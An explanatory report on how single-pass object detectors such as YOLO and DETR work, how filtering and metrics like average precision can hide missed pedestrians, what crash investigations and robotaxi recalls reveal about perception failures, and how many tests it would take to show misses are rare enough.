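# The Reliability of Single-Pass Object Detection in Safety-Critical Perception

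## What does a single-pass detector output, and what is it compared with?

An object detector takes in an image and returns a list of boxes marking the objects it finds, each with a class label such as "pedestrian" or "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A single-pass detector, also called a single-stage or one-shot detector, produces the whole list in one run of a neural network over the whole image. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, the best-known family of single-pass detectors. Its network processed 45 images per second, while R-CNN, an earlier method that ran a classifier over about 2,000 regions of each image, needed more than 40 seconds per image.

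That speed makes single-pass detectors attractive for cars, trains, aircraft and robots, where detection errors can hurt someone. Anyone who wants to rely on a detector there has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use includes the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. A detector can overlook a pedestrian even when its hardware and software work as designed. The standard ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers such hazards, which come from a function's limitations rather than from a fault.

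### From pixels to 8,400 candidates

YOLO26, the version of YOLO described in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), is a good example of how a detector processes an image. Software first resizes the image, typically to 640 by 640 pixels. The backbone, a long stack of convolutional layers, then turns the pixels into feature maps, which are increasingly coarse grids whose cells each hold numbers summarising one patch of the image. Next, the neck combines these grids into a feature pyramid, which gives the fine grids some context and the coarse ones some detail.

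The pyramid has three levels, whose cells lie 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart (engineers call this spacing the stride). A 640 × 640 pixel image gives grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, or 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 cells. For each cell, the network's last part, the prediction head, outputs one candidate box, with four numbers for its position and size and one score for each class. With the 80 classes of COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs, the raw output is a block of 84 × 8,400 numbers, however many objects the image contains.

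The original YOLO was much coarser. It divided the picture into 7 × 7 cells with two boxes each, for a total of 98, and each cell could predict only one class, so it did badly on small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds. Its confidence score was explicitly defined as the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by how well the box should fit it. The newer head gives only a score per class, which may or may not be usable as a probability.

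The grid affects which objects a detector can learn to find, even before any filtering. During training, YOLO-type detectors assign each labelled object to grid points that fall inside its box. An object narrower than the finest grid spacing of 8 pixels, such as a pedestrian far ahead of a road vehicle, may contain no grid point, and Jocher and colleagues point out that it then contributes nothing to training. To prevent this, YOLO26 enlarges such boxes during the assignment step only. In several versions from YOLOv8 to YOLO11, the edge of a box could lie at most 480 pixels from its grid point. In a 1,280-pixel image, this limit can cut off a large object, such as a lorry directly in front of the vehicle.

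### Two filters, and how a person gets lost in them

No braking system can use 8,400 boxes. The usual software thins them out in two steps.

The detector first discards every box that scores below the confidence threshold. The public demonstration of YOLO26 by Ultralytics, the company that develops it, uses a threshold of 0.25. The remaining boxes usually include several for the same object, because neighbouring cells respond to it together. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the next highest-scoring box still left.

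Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two boxes overlap. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, and it runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. For example, if two boxes are each 60 pixels wide and 180 tall, and the second is 10 pixels to the right of the first, they share 50 × 180 = 9,000 square pixels. Together they cover 10,800 + 10,800 − 9,000 = 12,600 square pixels. Their IoU is 9,000 / 12,600, or 0.71, just above the demonstration's limit of 0.70.

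Now put those two boxes in an invented street scene. One adult stands almost directly behind another, a child stands further off, and there is a signpost. Five of the 8,400 candidates, all with the label "pedestrian", matter:

| Candidate | Horizontal extent (pixels) | Score | Threshold 0.25 | NMS at IoU 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, adult in front | 100–160 | 0.90 | kept | kept |
| A2, adult in front again | 102–162 | 0.84 | kept | deleted (IoU with A1 0.94) |
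| B1, adult behind | 110–170 | 0.78 | kept | deleted (IoU with A1 0.71) |
| D1, signpost | 300–320 | 0.24 | discarded | – |
| C1, child | 400–412 | 0.22 | discarded | – |

The network produced a good box for each of the three people, but the system receives only one. The score threshold removed the child's box along with the signpost's. NMS removed a real adult's high-scoring box by the same rule that rightly removed A2. Different settings would replace these errors with others. A score threshold of 0.20 would keep the child's box but also the signpost's, and an overlap limit of 0.75 would keep the second adult's box but leave more true duplicates elsewhere.

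How much either loss matters depends on the rest of the system. A car that brakes for the adult in front also avoids the adult behind, at least for the moment, but no other detection would make it brake for the child.

In a safety argument, "the detector" therefore has to mean the network together with its filters and their settings. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different formal definition, which includes NMS in the detector but treats the confidence threshold as a parameter for the user to set. Under both definitions, someone has to choose the filter settings.

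### Counting what went right and wrong

Evaluators score a detector by comparing its boxes with hand-drawn ones. A detector's box is a correct detection if it has the right class and its IoU with an object's hand-drawn box reaches a chosen level, often 0.5. Each object can match only one of the detector's boxes. Any other box, including a second box on an object that already has a match, is a false detection (false positive). An object with no matching box is a miss (false negative).

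Precision is the share of output boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. In the street scene, with boxes that fit well and a threshold of 0.25, precision is 1 out of 1, but recall is 1 out of 3 because the detector missed two people. At a threshold of 0.20, the output is A1, D1 and C1, and precision and recall are both 2 out of 3.

Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The evaluator lowers the threshold, records the precision at each level of recall, and takes the area under the resulting curve. In the example, the detector covers the first third of recall at a precision of 1 and the next third at a precision of 2/3. It never reaches the last third because NMS deleted the second adult's box. AP is therefore (1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3, or about 0.56. On COCO, evaluators repeat this at ten IoU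 levels from 0.50 to 0.95 and average over the levels and the classes. They usually report the result on a scale of 0 to 100 and call it AP or mAP (mean average precision).

So AP counts the detection of the child, even though the system never reports the child at its working threshold of 0.25. Benchmarks in practice also count low-scoring boxes. Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025), in *RF-DETR*, ran the YOLO models in their comparison at a threshold of 0.01, which they call standard, but few systems would act on boxes with scores that low. A high AP means that the detector ranks good boxes above bad ones, but it doesn't show how many people the detector will miss at the threshold an engineer picks.

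The required IoU is also harder to meet for small objects, and Redmon and colleagues noted a similar imbalance in their own training objective. Shifting a box sideways by 3 pixels reduces its IoU to 0.90 for an adult 60 pixels wide, but to 0.60 for the child, who is 12 pixels wide. If the required IoU is 0.75, the child's box counts as a false detection and the child as a miss, even though the box was accurate enough for a vehicle to act on.

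Detection metrics do not include a false positive rate, which for a medical test is the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. Calculating one would require counting true negatives, which in detection would be rectangles that contain no object and that the detector left unmarked. A 640 × 640 image holds about 42 billion rectangles even when their edges must lie on whole pixels, and almost all of them would be true negatives. Counting only the network's own candidates would make the total depend on the design, with 8,400 for one detector and 300 for another viewing the same street. With either count, a detector that never output anything would have an accuracy close to 100%. Engineers therefore report false detections per image, per kilometre or per hour.

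### Two-stage detectors and the DETR family

Single-pass detectors are traditionally compared with two-stage detectors, which first propose regions and then classify and refine each one. The standard example is *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). A small region proposal network slides over the feature map and scores nine reference boxes, called anchors, at each position for whether they contain an object of any kind. A typical image has about 20,000 anchors. NMS at an IoU of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 proposals, and further layers assign a class to each of the best 300 and adjust its box. With a large backbone, this took 198 milliseconds per image on the hardware of the time.

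The extra look can reject background or correct a box. It cannot recover an object that no proposal covered.

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, the "detection transformer", which doesn't need NMS. A transformer is a network in which each element of the input can use information from every other. DETR has a fixed number of slots, called object queries, and each slot outputs either one box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one slot, choosing the pairing with the smallest total error in class and box placement. The remaining slots must output "no object", so a second box on the same pedestrian counts as an error and the network learns not to produce it.

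The first DETR trained slowly and did worse than Faster R-CNN on small objects. Later work sped up the training, and *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids for blind people, describes RT-DETR (2024) as the first transformer detector to run in real time. These networks output all their boxes in one pass, so they are also single-pass detectors in the sense used above. Robinson and colleagues, however, call their model "single-stage" only when its transformer decoder is removed.

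At the end of 2026 most of the leading real-time designs belong to this family. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GTR*, compared their own detector with YOLO26, RF-DETR and ECDet, a compact detector with 300 queries from *EdgeCrafter* (2026). They took the accuracy figures of the other three from the published sources and timed all four on one desktop graphics card. For the largest size in the comparison:

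| Detector | NMS | COCO AP | AP, small objects | AP, large objects | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26-X | optional, off for this AP | 56.9 | 41.3 | 72.7 | 3.1 |
| RF-DETR-X | none | 58.6 | 40.3 | 76.2 | 3.2 |
| ECDet-X | none | 57.9 | 38.7 | 76.1 | 3.0 |
| GTR-X | none | 59.4 | 42.1 | 76.4 | 2.1 |

Speed is no longer much of a reason to choose between them. On NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Thor, a computer built for vehicles, the GTR models took between 2.3 and 8.8 milliseconds. Every detector in the table does far worse on small objects (on COCO, those covering less than 32 × 32 pixels) than on large ones. This gap matters more for safety than speed does, because distant people appear small in an image.

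Most YOLO versions still depend on NMS. YOLOv10 introduced a way to do without it, and YOLO26 has two heads on one backbone, a dense head with 8,400 candidates and an NMS-free head that outputs at most 300 boxes. Jocher and colleagues present the NMS-free head as the default, but Ultralytics has since made the dense head the default in its software because, with NMS, it scores 0.6 to 0.8 points higher on COCO. Some hardware formats cannot run the NMS-free head and fall back to the dense one on export. A safety engineer therefore cannot tell from the name "YOLO26" on a data sheet whether NMS is running, and has to check the file that goes into the vehicle.

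Its successor was still unreleased in mid-September 2026. Roboflow, which develops RF-DETR, says in its preview *What Is YOLO27?* that the medium and large sizes will use queries without NMS and the small sizes will keep NMS by default.

Removing NMS eliminates only one of the two causes of missed people in the street scene. YOLO26's NMS-free head still applies a confidence threshold, so it can still miss the child for the same reason as before. Whether the adult behind gets a separate box now depends on what the network learned about people standing close together, instead of a fixed overlap limit such as 0.70 that an engineer could inspect or change.

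### What "staged" and "one-shot" can mean

"Two-stage" describes the inside of a network. Ren and colleagues call Faster R-CNN "a single, unified network", and its proposing and classifying parts work from the same feature maps. A system can also have stages in another sense, with a separate component after the detector that tests its output. A detect-then-verify pipeline is a detector followed by such a checking stage, which accepts, rejects or supplements the boxes. (Safety engineers also use "verification" for assurance work before deployment, which is a different activity.)

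The two senses are independent. Faster R-CNN on its own has two stages and no check on its output, while a YOLO detector followed by a checker is single-pass and checked. One such checker is MetaDetect, which Andéol and colleagues describe as an auxiliary network on top of a detector, trained to tell its correct detections from its false ones. In the paper that introduced YOLO, Redmon and colleagues already used their single-pass network to rescore the boxes of Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, which reduced the number of background patches mistaken for objects. It is harder to say whether a checking stage makes a vehicle safer, since a checker that only rejects boxes cannot recover objects the detector missed.

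"One-shot detection" can mean detection in one pass over the image, which is the sense relevant to the safety question. In much of machine learning, though, "one-shot" refers to learning a new class from a single example. Some detectors come close to this by accepting a reference picture in place of a class name, as the YOLOE-26 extension of YOLO26 does. This affects how a user specifies what to look for, and a detector may offer it whether or not it is single-pass.

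## Which detection errors have led to crashes?

Crash investigations describe several kinds of perception failure. A system may never detect an object in its path. It may detect the object but keep changing its class, which disrupts the software that predicts where the object will go. It may also detect the object and then discard it as irrelevant, or draw a bounding box that leaves out part of it. False detections can make a vehicle brake unnecessarily.

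Investigators and manufacturers rarely disclose which detector a vehicle used, so nobody can use these crashes to compare single-pass with two-stage detectors. Several of the vehicles also carried radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). The cases are useful mainly for tracing how a detection error affects tracking, prediction and braking.

### Tempe: a pedestrian whose class kept changing

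At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo with one human operator on board, was driving itself at about 45 mph. It had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

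Uber's system classified each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system stopped using an object's previous positions whenever its class changed. It also gave "other" objects no goal, treated them as standing still, and ignored them unless directly in the car's path.

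| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | standing still | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | standing still after each switch, otherwise along the left lane | none |
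| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | recognises an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert, plans to slow gradually |

The system tracked the pedestrian for 4.4 seconds before it predicted a collision. It needed her successive positions to work out that she was crossing the road, but it lost them each time it reclassified her. When a classification briefly held, it was wrong, and the system predicted that she would travel along the left lane like a car or a cyclist. It could have predicted a crossing path from her speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The NTSB attributed this to a design that did not account for jaywalkers.

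The car first detected the pedestrian early enough to stop before hitting her. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was still 243 feet (74 metres) away. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second, but even within those limits the car could have stopped in about 42 metres.

Average precision would not have exposed the label changes that erased the woman's track, because evaluators score each image separately. A well-placed box around her with the label "bicycle" counts as one miss and one false detection, whether the wrong label stays the same or keeps changing.

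Other safeguards failed too. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it criticised Uber's oversight and its decision to cut the crew from two operators to one. Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that braking active, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

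After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changes. Uber replayed the sensor data from Tempe through a new version and told the NTSB that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The new version included other changes, so the replay does not isolate the effect of keeping previous positions.

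### The price of avoiding false alarms

When Uber's system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back its brakes for one second by design. Uber had introduced this "action suppression" to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid the woman within its braking limits. The software did not brake hard just to lessen an impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

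The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much this caution affected the impact speed. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, as hard as its limits allowed, it would have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later let braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Neither figure allows for any delay in the brakes. So the suppression alone made a fairly small difference this late in the sequence, smaller than that made by the limit on how quickly braking could build up.

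Uber still had reason to worry about needless braking, which can lead to a rear-end collision. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB's count does not show how many of these followed needless braking. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the suppression and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

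A team with the same worry could instead raise the detector's confidence threshold, but the detector would then miss more people like the child in the street scene.

### Obstacles that the system never detected

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) surveys four fatal collisions and concludes that the most common fault is failing to detect that an obstacle exists. In the Tempe collision, the sensors picked up the victim more than five seconds before the crash. In the other three, the system did not detect the obstacle at all. One car missed a truck in its path and took no evasive action, another missed a white semi-trailer, and a third missed a crash attenuator, a cushion that absorbs the impact of vehicles heading for a fixed barrier.

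That conclusion rests on three of four cases. Bansal and colleagues left out the deaths covered by sixteen other references because no public investigation reports were available, and they say only that these deaths seem to follow the same pattern. They also warn that their table describes how each system responded, not necessarily what caused the crash. Their paper then proposes an independent check for obstacles, so this is the fault that interested them most.

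"Not detected" can also cover several faults. The network may have produced no usable box, a filter may have deleted a good one, or later software may have discarded the object. An engineer would fix these in different places, but the survey does not distinguish between them. In Tempe, detecting an obstacle would not have been enough. The woman was outside the car's lane until about 1.5 seconds before impact, so the system also had to determine that she was moving into it.

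A larger set of cases comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) since October 2024. FSD is a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. It relies on cameras alone, so it is the closest of these cases to a standalone camera detector. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. The investigation covered about 2.41 million vehicles before NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. The upgrade raised the number to about 3.2 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

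The alleged defect is in FSD's runtime monitor, which should detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found further crashes in which the monitor did not detect the poor visibility or warned the driver too late. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Poor visibility therefore affected both the detector and its safeguard. Tesla concluded that an updated monitor might have made a difference in three of the nine counted crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

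Outsiders have little information about how often FSD fails to detect objects. In July 2026, more than 20 months into the investigation, NHTSA was still asking Tesla for the greatest distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Hill and Parkinson found three further deaths in heavily redacted federal records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). Those records establish that a driver-assistance system was reportedly engaged, but do not establish that it failed to detect something.

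### Perception faults in robotaxi recalls

Robotaxi companies have filed several recalls since 2025 and resolve most of them with software updates. Some of the filings name perception, but they seldom separate it from planning. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, is typical. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones on six occasions. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo said the cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The update changed both recognition and priorities, so it is unclear which was at fault. An object detector could also put a correct box around every cone without the car recognising that the row of cones closes the lane.

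On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One followed eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes, none of which caused a collision.

The other followed a crash on 8 May, which AutoSpies described in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A police officer directing traffic had waved a Waymo car to a stop. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Since no camera-based detector can be expected to report a person hidden from its cameras, the failure was that the car dropped its earlier, correct observation of the officer too soon, much as Uber's software had dropped the pedestrian's previous positions.

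Zoox issued a smaller recall, of 105 robotaxis, in July 2026 after a hard-braking incident in heavy smoke at a fire scene, according to Campbell (2026), in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*. The head of NHTSA called the failure to detect such emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", the same term that ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, uses for the limitations it covers.

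Public cases in which a box of the wrong extent clearly caused a crash are harder to find. The most likely candidates are among Waymo's earlier recalls, which involved gates and chains, telephone poles, and towed vehicles, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 vehicles and followed what the Los Angeles Times called minor crashes involving obstacles in the road (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). A detector could plausibly misjudge the extent of a chain because it is thin, or of a towed vehicle because its outline is unusual. But the cars may also have missed these objects completely, or detected them correctly and planned a bad path.

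In two other cases, detection seems to have worked, and a better detector would probably not have prevented the problem. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because a car might detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerned cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations it was examining had happened after Waymo's update, according to the Straits Times article *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

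Even an immediate detection can come too late. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation covering 3,067 vehicles (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). According to Waymo, as reported in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and the car detected the child at once and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If so, the car could have avoided the child only by driving more slowly past the SUV before the child came into view.

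None of these recalls and investigations gives an error rate. The company that filed most of them says its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, based on its own data from 170 million driverless miles, the Los Angeles Times reported. The claim can still be true, since a large fleet will run into rare failures often enough to need recalls.

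## How rare must misses be, and how much testing would show it?

Before launch, a manufacturer has to decide how many misses are acceptable. It starts by setting a limit on harm, such as a maximum number of severe collisions per hour of driving. The SOTIF standard calls this limit an acceptance criterion. Most misses hurt nobody, so a detector can be allowed to miss objects far more often than the vehicle is allowed to crash. The lower the chance that a miss leads to harm, the more misses are acceptable.

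Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe how the standard breaks that chance down into exposure, controllability and severity. For missed pedestrians, the calculation is:

severe collisions per hour = encounters per hour × share of encounters missed × share of misses that end in a collision × share of collisions that are severe

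Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is one severe collision in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) and that the car has to brake for a pedestrian in its path once every 10 hours. Suppose also that when the detector misses the pedestrian, another sensor, the driver or the pedestrian prevents a collision 9 times out of 10, and that 1 collision in 10 is severe. To stay within the limit, the detector can miss the pedestrian in at most 10⁻⁷ / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁴ of these encounters, or 1 in 10,000.

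Each factor needs its own evidence, because errors in the factors multiply. If the last two factors were each 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 10, the detector could miss only about 1 encounter in 110,000. The driver's contribution is especially easy to overestimate. In Tempe, the operator who should have prevented the collision was watching television. The factors can also change with the system, since an automated car's driving style affects which situations it gets into.

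### Which misses count

Average precision (AP) doesn't separate the misses in this calculation from harmless ones. It gives every object of a class the same weight, so a pedestrian in front of the bumper counts no more than one on a distant pavement. It also doesn't account for the working threshold or the order of frames.

Several metrics give some objects more weight than others. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, score each object on its distance, whether it is on a collision course, and its time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Weighted recall is the detected objects' share of the total weight. Suppose a scene contains one nearby pedestrian with a weight of 0.9 and nine distant pedestrians with weights of 0.05 each. A detector that misses only the nearby pedestrian has an ordinary recall of 0.9 but a weighted recall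 of 0.45 / 1.35, or about 0.33. If it misses only one of the distant pedestrians, ordinary recall is still 0.9, but weighted recall is about 0.96.

Choosing the weights is itself a safety judgement. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats an object as critical if it is closer than a calculated safety distance. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that time to collision needs a cut-off and covers only objects on a collision course. Under that measure, a child walking along the kerb would get no weight until they turned into the road. *EPSM* (2025) therefore adds the time and distance of the closest encounter, and the likely severity of a collision.

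The position of a box matters too. A box that puts a lorry two metres too far away can have the same IoU as one that puts it two metres too close, but only the first makes the car brake late. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) puts errors that make a situation look safer than it is in the same group as misses. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a score that favours boxes that cover the whole object and are no farther away than it is. Combined with a standard detection score, it had a correlation of 0.93 with the collision rate in simulated driving, compared with 0.70 for mean AP. They also trained a driving network to give more weight to the near side of objects. On recorded drives, the share of its planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while its standard detection score fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5. These results are for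 the team's own metric and training method, but they show that safety can improve even when a benchmark score falls slightly.

Another approach measures how detection errors affect the vehicle's plans. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced a score that compares the path planned from the detector's boxes with the path planned from the true objects. Ceccarelli and Montecchi applied it to two detectors on ten recorded sequences. The detector with the lower AP (0.32 against 0.45) had a far better median planning score (0.99 against 22.7, where 0 is perfect). They attribute this difference to the planner's use of each object's size, orientation and speed, which AP doesn't capture.

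They also tried keeping every box that seemed critical, whatever its confidence score. This recovered a bus that the threshold had removed, but the extra false detections worsened the median score from 22.7 to 27.3. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that planning scores are comparable only when the planner is the same, and a small change of path can still be dangerous. No weighted metric gives collisions per hour, so engineers still need the calculation above.

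### From frames to encounters

Detector tests usually score individual frames, but a car has many frames in which to detect a pedestrian. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 5% of frames and braking fails only after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing five given frames is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. In an encounter of 30 frames, a run of five misses can start at many points, so the chance rises to about 8 in a million, which is still well below 1 in 10,000.

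Now suppose that the detector never detects 1% of pedestrians, perhaps because they use wheelchairs or carry large objects, and misses the others at random in about 4% of frames. About 1% of encounters now fail, which is 100 times the limit, but the frame miss rate is still 5%, so a frame-level score would not distinguish this detector from the previous one.

The length of gaps in detection also matters in simulation. In simulated tests of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate helped prevent collisions only up to a rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect.

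Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, connect frames to crashes more formally. They multiply the probability of a dangerous situation, the probability of a hazardous series of misses in that situation, and the probability that such a series ends in a crash. They then split the middle factor by perception conditions, such as weather or crowding, which affect the detector but not the way the car drives:

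P(hazardous misses) = sum over conditions of P(condition) × P(hazardous misses in that condition)

Their example is a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, with a lidar detector running at 10 frames per second. The tracker forgets a vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and an interruption of braking for 5 more frames can cause a crash, so a crash takes at least 14 misses. The longest approach lasts 55 frames. Salay and colleagues measured the frame miss rate on KITTI, a set of recorded drives in and around Karlsruhe, and assumed independent misses:

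| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Share of scenes (upper bound) | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 0.000011 | 0.000089 |

The total is about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of it, even though the detector missed slightly fewer vehicles in them. With only 67 frames, the upper bound on the miss rate is high, and the chance of 14 misses rises steeply with that rate. At the measured rate of 4.5%, that chance would be about 1 in 10 million. More test data from crowded scenes could therefore lower the calculated risk without changing the detector.

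Salay and colleagues give the final bound as 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per state, where a state lasts a tenth of a second. This amounts to one crash in about 5,000 km. The bound is deliberately pessimistic in assuming a stopped vehicle at every intersection and a crash after every series of 14 misses. However, it is optimistic in assuming that misses are independent. They accept this assumption for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the detector may miss in frame after frame. They suggest that misses caused by rain may be independent, while misses caused by a car's reflective surface will persist. If the detector consistently missed 1% of stopped vehicles, the same calculation would give a crash every 50 km. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the case, with its 9 + 5 misses, for a camera detector.

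*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a detector's required miss rate from the safety requirement for a whole aircraft system. The system uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs during taxiing and alerts the pilots when they approach one. The pilots should see the sign anyway, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows once per 1,000 flight hours. The detector's share of this allowance is 2 unconfirmed signs per 10,000 taxi operations. The detector gets 12 images of a sign, and the software confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6. If misses are independent, a miss rate of 10% per image would leave about 5 signs in 100,000 unconfirmed, so Pai sets 10% as the requirement.

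Pai acknowledges that successive images of a sign are not independent. He defends assuming independence to set requirements but says that engineers cannot use the assumption to verify them. Even as a requirement, the 10% figure is too weak on its own. A detector that misses the same 10% of signs in all 12 images would meet it and still fail 500 times as often as allowed. Engineers would have to test the detector directly against the limit for whole signs.

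### Passing a test with no failures

How many tests would that take? Suppose each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of passing n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that only just exceeds the limit p should have at most a small chance δ of passing, so

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, and therefore n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p).

The inequality changes direction in the last step because ln(1 − p) is negative. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(δ) is about −3, which gives the rule n ≥ 3/p.

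| Limit to demonstrate at 95% confidence | Tests needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| Misses in 5% of frames | 59 independent frames |
| 2 unconfirmed signs in 10,000 | 15,000 independent approaches to a sign |
| 1 missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters | 30,000 independent encounters |
| 1 severe collision in 10 million hours | 30 million hours |

Thirty million hours is about 3,400 years of non-stop driving for a single car. Waymo has reported 170 million driverless miles, which is 8.5 million hours at an assumed average of 20 mph, and the software changed during that time. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) notes that testing against a limit of one fatality per billion hours would take several billion hours. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compared classical and Bayesian calculations for fatality rates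 and found the required mileage prohibitive in every example.

These numbers are minimums, and many good systems would fail such a test. A system with a tenth of the permitted failure rate still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3/p tests. Engineers can allow one failure, which raises the number of tests to about 4.7/p, but only if they decide this in advance. Betschinske and colleagues point out that extending a test after a failure gives an unsafe system too great a chance of passing.

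### What counts as one test

The formula requires independent units, meaning pieces of test data that can count as separate observations, so the test should count encounters rather than frames. This greatly increases the testing time. A camera running at 10 frames per second records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, but with one encounter every 10 hours, 30,000 encounters take 300,000 hours.

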